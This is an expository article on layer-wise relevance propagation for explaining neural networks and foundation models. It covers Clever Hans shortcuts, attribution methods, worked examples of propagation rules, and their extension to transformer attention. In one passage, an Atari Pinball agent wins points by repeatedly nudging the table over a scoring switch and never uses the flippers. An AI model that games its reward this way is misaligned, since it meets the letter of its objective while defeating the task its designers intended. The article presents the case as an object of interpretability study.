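# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the prediction strategies of foundation models

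## Foundation models and the question of what a prediction rests on

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single outputs of a neural network. It starts from one number, such as the network's score for the label "horse" on a photograph, and divides that number among the parts of the network that contributed to it, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. A group in Berlin introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers. It now has versions for language models and other large networks, where researchers mostly use it to find out what a model relies on, including when the model is right for a bad reason.

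### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute an activation, the network multiplies every activation in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In many image networks that function is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero:

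a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

Here a_j is an activation in the layer below, w_jk is the weight from neuron j to neuron k, and b_k is the bias. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 1 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.5, the sum is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5, so the activation is 1. If the second input rises to 6, the sum falls to −0.5, which the rectifier turns into 0. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

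Nonlinearity makes a network's predictions difficult to explain because the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others. A network without nonlinearity would reduce to a single weighted sum, and each input's contribution would be its value times its weight.

The last layer gives a raw score, or logit, for each class or each possible next word. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit has no absolute scale.

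Most large models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A language transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of often several thousand numbers. An image transformer does much the same with small square patches. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

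Attention moves information between positions. For each token, the block multiplies its current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key scores how well the two match. In a text generator, only the current token and those before it are scored. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and the output at the current position is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A block runs many of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

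The feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each position separately by applying a matrix, a nonlinearity, and another matrix. As is typical of current language models, the block described in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) has a gated MLP, which multiplies two intermediate vectors element by element, and a normalization step before each part. Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation; RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, leaves out the subtraction.

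Each part of the block adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, and the running sum at a position is called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes this stream as the only channel through which information passes between a transformer's components across layers. After the last block, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits. Because everything entered the stream by addition, each logit is a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding, if the final normalization is held fixed. The sum alone does not show how much each word of the prompt contributed to the logit, because every term depends on everything earlier in the stack.

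### One model under many tasks

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The training generally needs no human labels, because a model can learn from the data itself, for example by predicting a hidden word from the rest of the text. The paper's examples were BERT and GPT-3 for language and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Adapting a model takes less data and computation than training it from scratch. A hospital group with a few hundred scans can keep a pretrained network's internal representations and train only a small classifier on top.

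A flaw in a foundation model also passes to every system built on it. By 2021, according to Bommasani and colleagues, almost all leading language-processing systems were adapted from a handful of models such as BERT and T5. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the developer of an openly released model can issue a fix but cannot make downstream developers adopt it.

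Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined such a case with chest X-rays in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They merged 2,597 older scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of them showing COVID-19, with 535 scans from a newer collection on GitHub. They then trained a small classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a pretrained medical model, to detect COVID-19. Its test accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but on the GitHub scans, whose variety is closer to hospital conditions, it flagged 40% of the patients who did not have COVID-19. In the pairs of scans that the team examined, PubMedCLIP represented COVID-positive images as similar because of lettering printed on them. The small classifier inherited this flaw, and any other classifier built on PubMedCLIP could inherit it too.

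### Right answers from the wrong cue

The effect in that paper's title is named after a horse. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to add, divide, tell the time and read, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen concluded in September 1904 that no tricks were involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. In *Clever Hans* (1907), Pfungst concluded that questioners tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when the horse reached it, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax. Von Osten did not know that he was giving a signal.

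Von Osten's exhibitions in effect tested the horse with the cue always present, so asking a thousand more questions in the same way would have confirmed the horse's score without showing how he got it.

Developers test machine learning models in much the same way. They hold back part of their data, run the trained model on it and count the errors. The held-back part usually comes from the same collection as the training data, so it contains the same accidental correlations. Accuracy also measures only whether the answers match the labels, so two models that give identical answers get the same score even if they reached them differently. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers with excellent test accuracy on horses and found that one depended on a watermark. Splitting the test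 data, as with the X-rays, can expose such a shortcut, but only to someone who already suspects where to split.

Two such models differ in their prediction strategy, the recurring combination of input features and internal steps by which a model reaches its outputs. A Clever Hans strategy gives right answers by relying on a feature irrelevant to the task. Whether a feature is irrelevant is a judgement about the task, and people can disagree about it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played the Atari game Pinball at better than human level. It never used the flippers. Instead, it moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table repeatedly so that the ball kept rolling across the switch. This is a rational way to score under the software's rules, but the same shaking would soon end the game on a physical machine.

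### Ways to attribute a prediction

To discover a strategy that nobody suspected, we need a way to trace an output back to what produced it. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input feature or internal component contributed to an output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define these scores relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image. Their reason is that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause.

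One way to test whether a prediction depends on a feature is to remove the feature and run the model again. Occlusion analysis does this patch by patch over an image and records each drop in the score, R_i = f(x) − f(x without feature i). It works even on models available only through a web service, but it is slow because it needs one run per patch. A photograph with a gray square in it may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone. Occlusion can also miss features that are redundant. If a score is the larger of two features and both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each of them one half by averaging a feature's effect over all combinations of the others. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so practical versions such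 as SHAP can only sample them.

Gradients take far less computation, since one backward pass yields all of them. A gradient measures sensitivity, or how fast the output would change if a feature changed slightly. It doesn't account for whether the feature is present in the input, an objection that LRP's developers raised in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016). Gradient×input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. For a linear model without a bias, this divides the output correctly among the features. For a nonlinear model it can miss a contribution entirely, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the curve is flat beyond x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and x receives a score of zero. In deep networks gradients are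 also noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed video frames of a weightlifter to the image classifier VGG-16 and saw the gradient for "barbell" fluctuate much faster than the score. In transformers, according to *XAI for Transformers* (2022), attention heads and LayerNorm change the total of the gradient×input scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1. The scores always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. The user has to choose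 a baseline and compute the gradient 20 to 300 times, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) warns that the method can become less effective in large transformers.

Attention weights show where each head in a transformer took its information from, but they are an incomplete explanation of a prediction. A weight leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. The weights are also the same whichever logit one wants to explain, and they leave out the MLPs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, repeats an older objection: quite different attention patterns can produce nearly the same prediction, so the output does not identify one pattern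 as the reason. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to follow information through the whole stack, but it still starts from the weights alone. Corrected versions that include the vectors are better. Ferrando and colleagues report that these did well against gradient and removal methods on text classification benchmarks, though they add that rollout itself has been criticized for its simple assumptions.

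### Dividing the output backward

Bach, Binder and colleagues published LRP in July 2015, before the transformer existed, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Most of them worked at the Technical University of Berlin, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) or the Charité hospital. Fraunhofer HHI's retrospective, *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, calls LRP the first method to explain the decisions of neural networks systematically. That is generous, since Sundararajan and colleagues list gradient-based attribution from 2010 and 2013, and two other methods from 2014 that run backward through the network.

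Layer-wise relevance propagation is distinctive in how it divides a network's output score among the inputs. After the network runs forward, the method treats the score as the relevance of the output neuron and divides it among the neurons that fed that neuron, in proportion to what each contributed to its activation. It repeats this step layer by layer down to the pixels. The total relevance must stay the same from one layer to the next, a requirement known as conservation. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current that enters a junction also leaves it. If a network gives "cat" a score of 4, the relevances of the pixels should add up to 4, with positive values for pixels that count toward a cat and negative values for pixels that count against one. These values form a heatmap when laid over the image as colors.

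This procedure never alters the input, so it avoids questions about strange images, and with suitable rules it smooths out much of the noise in the gradient. It is also fast. In timings by Samek and colleagues, several of whom had developed LRP, it produced 204 explanations per second for VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion. However, the user needs access to the network's internals and a rule for every type of layer. Conservation alone does not determine those rules. Bach and colleagues gave an example of a way of dividing relevance that preserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign as the output, so that no pixel in a picture classified as a cat could count against that classification.

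## How relevance is passed back through a layer

LRP's backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so the software stores them while the network processes the input. The user then chooses the value to explain. During the backward pass, each neuron adds up the shares of relevance it receives from the neurons it fed, and a propagation rule determines the size of each share.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the rules work. Its inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and it has no biases:

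h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2) = 4

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2) = 1

output = h1 + 2h2 = 6

An explanation has to divide the 6 between x1 and x2.

### The basic rule and conservation

The simplest rule, often labeled LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the terms of the sum that activated it:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) R_j

Here x_i is the value of neuron i in the lower layer, w_ij is the weight from i to neuron j in the layer above, and R_j is the relevance already assigned to j. The numerator is what i contributed to j, and the denominator adds up the contributions of all neurons k that feed j. Bach and colleagues wanted the relevance passed down each connection to match the signal that had passed up it. The nonlinearity does not appear in the formula, so the rule also works for activation functions without a derivative.

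In the example, the output's sum consists of 4 from h1 and 2 from h2, so h1 gets a relevance of 4 and h2 gets 2. The next step divides these between the inputs:

| | To x1 | To x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From h1, relevance 4 | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | 4 |
| From h2, relevance 2 | −1/1 × 2 = −2 | 2/1 × 2 = 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Each row adds up to the relevance of the hidden neuron, so the total is 6 at the output, 6 in the hidden layer and 6 at the inputs. This is conservation, which for a whole network reads

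f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = …

with one sum for each layer. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by this requirement and its counterpart for single neurons, and not by any one formula, so many rules qualify. Even giving everything to the first pixel would conserve the total, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out. In the example, 3 and 3 would pass, and so would 6 and 0.

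The basic rule gives x1 no relevance because its two effects on the output cancel. It adds 2 to h1 and subtracts 1 from h2, which counts double in the output. While both hidden neurons are active, the whole network reduces to 3x2. Its gradient is (0, 3), so gradient×input also gives 0 and 6. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that the two methods agree in any network whose only activations are ReLUs. An active ReLU neuron's activation equals its sum, so the activation that enters its relevance cancels the sum in the denominator. This leaves the input times the weights along each path to the output, which is also what the chain rule gives for gradient×input.

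A relevance of zero fairly describes the net effect of x1. If we set x1 to 0, h1 falls to 2, h2 rises to 2, and the output stays at 6. But the zero alone doesn't show that x1 changed both hidden neurons.

### Choosing the number to explain

LRP usually starts from a logit rather than a probability. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) uses the output neuron's value before the softmax, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applied LRP to recordings of people walking, removes the softmax layer before starting. A probability depends on every logit, so the probability of "cat" can rise just because the score for "dog" fell.

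The user can explain any class, not only the one the model predicted. *What is relevant in a text document?* runs the backward pass separately for each possible topic of a document. In regression, where the output is a quantity such as temperature, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) allows the user to explain any single output value, or the sum or mean of several.

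A contrastive explanation starts from the difference between two logits. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it measures how much more probable one output is than the other. Suppose the example's output is the logit for class A, and a rival class B has the logit h1 + h2 = 5. The difference is then h2 = 1. All the relevance goes through h2, and the basic rule gives x1 a score of −1 and x2 a score of 2. So x1, which had no relevance when A was explained alone, counts against choosing A over B.

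The explanations of a network's two leading classes can be hard to tell apart. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, explained VGG-16's top two classes on 50 photographs and ranked the pixels by the size of their relevance. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.76 under the basic rule and 1.00, to two decimals, under each of the other rules they tested. Under those other rules, the choice of class makes a difference almost only in the last layer, and below it the relevance follows much the same routes for both classes. Starting from the difference between the two class scores cancels the relevance of hidden neurons that support both classes equally.

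### What happens to biases

A neuron's sum includes its bias, which doesn't come from any input. If h1 had a bias of 1, its activation would be 5 and the output 7. With the bias in the denominator, x1 and x2 would each get 2/5 of h1's relevance of 5, which is 2, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. The inputs would end up with 0 and 6 as before, for a total of one less than the output. In general, the inputs of neuron j together get R_j(1 − b_j/z_j), where z_j is the full sum including the bias b_j. If the bias is negative, they get more than R_j.

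One option is to leave this remainder with the bias. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes a convention that treats each bias as an extra neuron with an activation of 1. Conservation then holds exactly if the total includes these neurons. Bach and colleagues also allow the user to spread the remainder over the inputs, which makes the heatmap add up to the output but credits pixels with something they did not cause.

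Most of the output can end up with the biases. Gibaru and Nyiri applied the basic rule to VGG-16 on 200 photographs and found that, on average, 92% of the logit went to the biases, while the positive and negative scores of the pixels largely cancelled. When they followed only positive contributions, the biases' share was 16%. Readers therefore learn little about a heatmap from the claim that a method conserves relevance unless they also know how much of the total reached the pixels.

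### The ε, γ and αβ rules

The basic rule breaks down when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. Take a neuron with a relevance of 1 and contributions of 100 and −99.9. Its sum is 0.1, so the rule passes down 1,000 and −999. These add up to 1 but would swamp everything else in the heatmap. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

R_i = Σ_j x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

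With ε = 0.1, the neuron passes down 500 and −499.5. These now sum to 0.5, so the stabilizer has absorbed half the relevance. Neurons whose terms have a small sum lose the largest fraction. In the two-input network, setting ε = 1 in the hidden layer means that h1 passes down 3.2 of its 4 units of relevance but h2 only 1 of its 2, and the inputs get 0.6 and 3.6. The ε-rule thus gives up some conservation to damp neurons in which large terms cancel, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all the relevance.

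The γ-rule favors positive contributions and keeps the total. It replaces each weight w_ij with w_ij + γ·max(0, w_ij), in both the numerator and the denominator. When γ = 1, positive weights double and negative weights stay as they are. In the example:

- The output's weights become 2 and 4, so its terms are 8 and 4. The proportions have not changed, and h1 and h2 still get 4 and 2.
- The weights into h1 become 4 and 2, which makes both terms 4. Each input gets 2.
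- The weights into h2 become −1 and 2, with terms of −1 and 4 and a sum of 3. So x1 gets −1/3 × 2 = −0.67, and x2 gets 4/3 × 2 = 2.67.

The inputs end up with 1.33 and 4.67, which again add up to 6. The basic rule had passed −2 and 4 down from h2. With γ = 1, the negative message shrinks to a third of its size, so it no longer cancels what x1 gets from h1. As γ grows, the answer approaches 2 and 4, and at γ = 0 the basic rule returns. All of these answers add up to 6, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. Removing x1 leaves the output unchanged, so by that test the basic rule's zero is better here, and the case for the γ-rule has to come from larger networks.

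The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions as two separate pools:

R_i = Σ_j (α·z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β·z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻) R_j, with α − β = 1

Here z_ij⁺ is x_i w_ij if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and z_ij⁻ is the same for negative values. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the first part of the rule as relevance for the inputs that excited the neuron, and the second as counter-relevance for those that inhibited it. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so a β of 1 in later papers is a β of −1 in theirs. Two common settings are α1β0 (α = 1 and β = 0) and α2β1. With α1β0, only positive contributions count, and the example gives 2 and 4. With α2β1, evidence against the output appears as negative relevance.

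The α2β1 setting has a flaw that Gibaru and Nyiri say is left implicit in the literature. If a neuron has only positive contributions, there is nothing to subtract, and the usual implementations pass down twice its relevance. In the example, this doubling occurs at the output and again at h1, so the inputs receive 4 and 16, a total of 20 instead of 6. Gibaru and Nyiri correct this by dividing the relevance of such a neuron among its positive contributions without doubling it. This restores the total, and the inputs in the example receive 0 and 6.

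### Noise, and why the rules differ by layer

The reason to depart from the basic rule is easiest to see when a neuron switches off. If x2 stays at 2 while x1 rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the sum in h2 reaches zero at x1 = 2, and h2 outputs zero for any larger x1.

| x1 | Output | Basic rule (x1, x2) | γ-rule with γ = 1 (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 6.0 | 0, 6.0 | 3.62, 2.38 |
| 2.1 | 6.2 | 4.2, 2.0 | 4.2, 2.0 |

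When h2 switches off, the output barely changes, but the basic rule moves most of the relevance from x2 to x1. Just before that, h2 has an activation of only 0.1, the difference between two large terms, 2 and −1.9. The basic rule divides by that 0.1 and so passes down relevances of 4 and −3.8, which both disappear when h2 switches off. Gradient×input has the same jump. With γ = 1, the denominator is 2.1, so h2's influence shrinks gradually as its activation approaches zero. Samek and colleagues interpret the γ-rule as a smoothed version of the chain rule for gradients.

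A deep network has millions of such switches, and its gradient changes every time the input crosses one. Achtibat and colleagues call this gradient shattering and blame it for the noisy heatmaps of gradient×input in deep models. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the effect in VGG-16 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The noise typically flipped 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs. It also changed which activation was passed on in 2,785 max-pooling windows, which keep only the largest of several neighboring activations. The basic rule's heatmap changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% for α1β0.

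They also blurred patches of 200 photographs in order of relevance, and scored each rule by how much faster the logit fell when the most relevant patches were blurred first. The basic rule scored 0.053, hardly better than a random heatmap, while α1β0 and the corrected α2β1 both scored 0.431. This gap disappeared in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image network with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU, where the basic rule and a corrected α1β0 both scored 0.216.

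A rule that smooths relevance by ignoring negative contributions also ignores evidence against the output. Higgs and colleagues tested this on a small network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic convection. They used the ε-rule in every layer, or replaced it in the next-to-last layer with the γ-rule or the α1β0-rule. The ε and γ versions had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient×input, compared with 0.68 for the α1β0 version. They warn that in weather and climate, where a forecast often reflects a balance of opposing tendencies, rules favoring positive contributions can distort that balance. They suggest that such rules may still be suitable for finding what drives an extreme event such as a heatwave.

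For these reasons, practitioners usually combine rules. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle layers, and the zB-rule, which is meant for pixels, near the input. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the final classification layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers below it. Near the output, the signs of the contributions distinguish one class from another, so the rule there should keep both positive and negative contributions. In lower layers, the relevance has passed through many switches, so smoothing is more useful. Still, Higgs and colleagues ask users to justify the rule they pick for each layer.

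### Deriving the rules from a Taylor expansion

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by heuristics. Montavon and colleagues looked for a principle behind the rules and proposed deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by taking its value at a reference point and adding a term for each input, which is the function's slope for that input at the reference point times the input's distance from its reference value. If the function is zero at the reference point, the approximation is the sum of these terms, and each term can serve as the relevance of its input. For a classifier that detects buildings, a good reference point would be the input photograph with the building blurred out. Finding such a point for a whole network requires a slow search that may fail.

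Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance R_j as a function of the layer below and looks for a nearby point x̃ at which that function is zero:

R_i = Σ_j (∂R_j/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

The point x̃ can differ for each neuron j. In the two-input network, the relevance of h2 is 2h2 = 2(−x1 + x2), which is zero wherever x1 equals x2. Any point on that line can be the reference. At (1, 1), for instance, x1 has the same value as in the actual input, so it gets nothing. The value of x2 is 1 higher than at the reference and the slope is 2, so x2 gets 2. That is the α1β0 rule, and other points on the line give other rules:

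| Reference point for h2 | Relevance h2 passes to x1 and x2 | Rule | Final scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2, 4 | Basic | 0, 6 |
| (0.67, 0.67) | −0.67, 2.67 | γ = 1 | 1.33, 4.67 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 2 | α1β0 | 2, 4 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1, 1 | w² | 4.2, 1.8 |

For h1, the basic, γ and α1β0 rules all have the reference point (0, 0). The w²-rule always uses the nearest point where the neuron's sum is zero, which is (−0.6, 1.2) for h1. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

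Montavon and colleagues chose among reference points by asking which inputs are possible. If an input can be any number, the nearest point is available and the w²-rule follows. But the inputs to a middle layer are usually ReLU activations, which cannot be negative, so a reference value of −0.6 makes no sense there. Their search among non-negative points leads to α1β0, which they call the z⁺-rule. Pixels have a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value h, and this gives the zB-rule, in which each input's share is proportional to

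x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻

where w_ij⁺ and w_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. A pixel with a value of zero gets nothing from the basic rule, however much its darkness mattered. Under the zB-rule it can get a share, because the rule measures a pixel's distance from the ends of its range.

They tested these rules on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. Each image showed two handwritten digits, and the network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Heatmaps of squared gradients put considerable relevance on the empty border of the image. A Taylor expansion of the whole network highlighted the right digit but lost much of the total relevance. The w²-rule and the zB-rule both conserved the total and kept every score positive, as the theory predicts. Both rules produced somewhat blurred heatmaps, but those of the zB-rule covered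 the digits completely and lined up with them better.

The derivation needs several assumptions:

- The function to explain is never negative, and zero means that the object is absent.
- A suitable reference point exists. Montavon and colleagues ensured this by forbidding positive biases. With a large positive bias, a neuron may stay active for every possible input.
- The relevance of a neuron depends on the layer below in a simple, known way. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* states this as R_j = x_j c_j, where x_j is the neuron's ReLU activation and c_j is a positive constant.

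In the example, the output is a weighted sum, so the last assumption holds exactly, with constants of 1 for h1 and 2 for h2. In a deeper network, c_j summarizes everything above neuron j and can change with the activations below. The derivation ignores that change, and later critics have focused on this step. The user must also choose a reference point, and a different point gives a different rule. Achtibat and colleagues later derived their rules for attention from the same kind of expansion.

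### Relevance as optimal transport

In their November 2026 paper, Gibaru and Nyiri proposed another foundation for the rules. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections that must balance at every hidden neuron. Many flows meet this condition, so they choose the one closest to a reference built from the forward pass, such as the contributions x_i w_ij. They measure the difference at every neuron by relative entropy, Σ p log(p/q), where p gives the proportions in which the flow divides the neuron's relevance and q gives the proportions in which the reference would divide it. Relative entropy is zero only when p equals q. Choosing a flow this way is a problem in entropic optimal transport, which studies how to move a quantity from one distribution to another while staying close to a reference.

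Exactly one conserving flow provably has zero relative entropy to the reference, as long as the reference does not sum to zero at any neuron that relevance passes through. If the reference consists of the positive contributions, α1β0 computes this flow. A weighted mixture of the positive and negative contributions gives the αβ-rule. The signed contributions give the basic rule, but this requires extending relative entropy, which normally applies only to non-negative quantities.

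The theorem shows that conservation and a reference together determine all the shares. This is less of a discovery than the word "optimal" may suggest, because the minimum is always zero and the best flow copies the reference's proportions at every neuron, as the rules already did. Gibaru and Nyiri say that the theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees that the result is faithful to the model. Like the Taylor derivation, it replaces the choice of a rule with another choice, in this case of a reference.

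The formulation has still been useful in practice, because it makes conservation a condition that every solution must meet, which exposed the fault in the αβ-rule. The same fault affects α1β0 wherever all of a neuron's contributions are negative. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, the fault typically lost 45% of the output, and the correction recovered it. The corrected rule also lets α and β vary from neuron to neuron. A version in which neurons send more of their relevance to positive contributions the more active they are scored 0.249 in the blurring test on ConvNeXt-Tiny, the best result among the rules tested there.

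They also derived a new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, by comparing the flow with the reference at each connection instead of each neuron. It is named after the iterative algorithm that computes it. Suppose one input feeds two hidden neurons equally, with contributions of 1 each, and these neurons contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The basic rule sends 4 units of relevance through the first hidden neuron, because it splits the output's relevance using only the last layer's contributions. The Sinkhorn rule also uses the equal contributions from the layer below and sends 3.33. On VGG-16, it scored 0.329 in the blurring test, against 0.431 for α1β0, and took 22 seconds per image instead of 0.16. The relevance it assigns also depends on the internal scale of the network. In the example above, multiplying the first hidden neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9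 leaves every output unchanged, but the relevance passing through that neuron rises from 3.33 to 4.29.

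## Rules for attention, normalization and position in transformers

The rules described so far divide a neuron's relevance among the terms of a weighted sum whose weights stay fixed after training. These rules cover much of a transformer. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are ordinary linear layers. Where a block adds its output to the residual stream, the ε-rule splits the relevance between the two summands in proportion to their values. An activation function with a single input passes all its relevance to that input.

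The standard LRP rules don't fit attention, softmax and normalization, because the numbers by which these operations multiply or divide also depend on the input. Researchers have largely settled on one treatment of normalization, but they still disagree about whether attention weights should receive relevance.

### Where the older rules break down

Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens whose value vectors are, for simplicity, the single numbers 4 and −4, with attention weights 0.75 and 0.25. The head's output is then 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2. Suppose the relevance propagated back to this output is also 2.

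We can apply the basic rule to this sum in two ways. Treating the attention weights as fixed gives the values relevances of 3 and −1, and treating the values as fixed gives the attention weights the same relevances. Doing both distributes 4 units of relevance when only 2 arrived. Gradient×input also double-counts, because the derivative of a product ab with respect to a is b, so a and b each receive ab. Ten such products in a row would multiply the total by 1,024.

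The attention weights are themselves computed from raw matching scores, called attention logits. Here the logits could be ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0, which softmax turns into 0.75 and 0.25. Each logit is in turn the product of a query and a key. If we apply gradient×input all the way back to the queries and keys, the values receive a total relevance of 2, the query 1.65 and the keys 1.65, so a head with a relevance of 2 passes on 5.3.

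In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues derived a formula for this error. In the formula's simplest form, the excess is twice the covariance between the attention logits and the vectors that the head averages, multiplied by the gradient at the head's output. The covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the model computes the logits from those same vectors. It can be positive or negative, so some heads get too large a share of the explanation and others too small a share.

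Softmax caused a different failure in early versions of LRP for attention. Some versions passed the relevance of each attention weight to its own logit. Others used a Taylor expansion and spread the relevance that belonged to no input evenly over all inputs. Both approaches keep the total relevance constant, but Achtibat and colleagues showed that they can give relevance to a logit whose value is zero, which makes the relevance values explode in the next step. Suppose the second attention weight in the example passes a relevance of −0.5 to its logit, which is 0 because two query–key products of 2 and −2 cancel. The ε-rule then divides by ε alone. With ε = 0.000001, the two products get relevances of minus one million and plus one million.

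The problem also occurs in real models. Achtibat and colleagues gave a language model a passage about Mount Everest and asked how high climbers got in 1922. With either of the two older treatments of softmax, relevances reached magnitudes of up to 10^15 and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With CP-LRP or AttnLRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

Gradient×input can lose nearly all the relevance at a normalization layer. RMSNorm, for example, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling every entry also doubles the divisor and leaves the output unchanged. The sum of all gradient×input scores measures how the output responds when every input grows by the same proportion, and here that response is zero. For the vector (3, 4), if the first output has a relevance of 1, gradient×input passes 0.64 to the first entry and −0.64 to the second.

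For LayerNorm, *XAI for Transformers* gives the fraction of the total that survives as

1 − Var/(Var + ε)

where Var is the variance of the vector's entries. The ε here is a small constant in LayerNorm itself that prevents division by zero, and has nothing to do with the ε-rule. Achtibat and colleagues describe the loss in the terms of a Taylor expansion: linearizing LayerNorm at the actual input leaves a constant that behaves like a bias, and this bias absorbs about 99% of the relevance. With the values they use, a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives an even larger share, 99.9999%. A typical language model has a normalization step just before its logits, so this loss would occur almost at the start of the backward pass.

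### CP-LRP: attention weights as constants

The remedy in *XAI for Transformers* is to hold the troublesome quantities constant. After the forward pass, the method keeps the attention weights at the values they took for this input and treats them like trained weights. The head then becomes a linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i p_ij / Σ_k x_k p_kj) R(y_j)

Here x_i is the vector at token i, p_ij is the attention weight position j gives to token i, and y_j is the head's output at position j. In the example, the values get relevance 3 and −1, and the query and keys get none. This is CP-LRP (conservative propagation).

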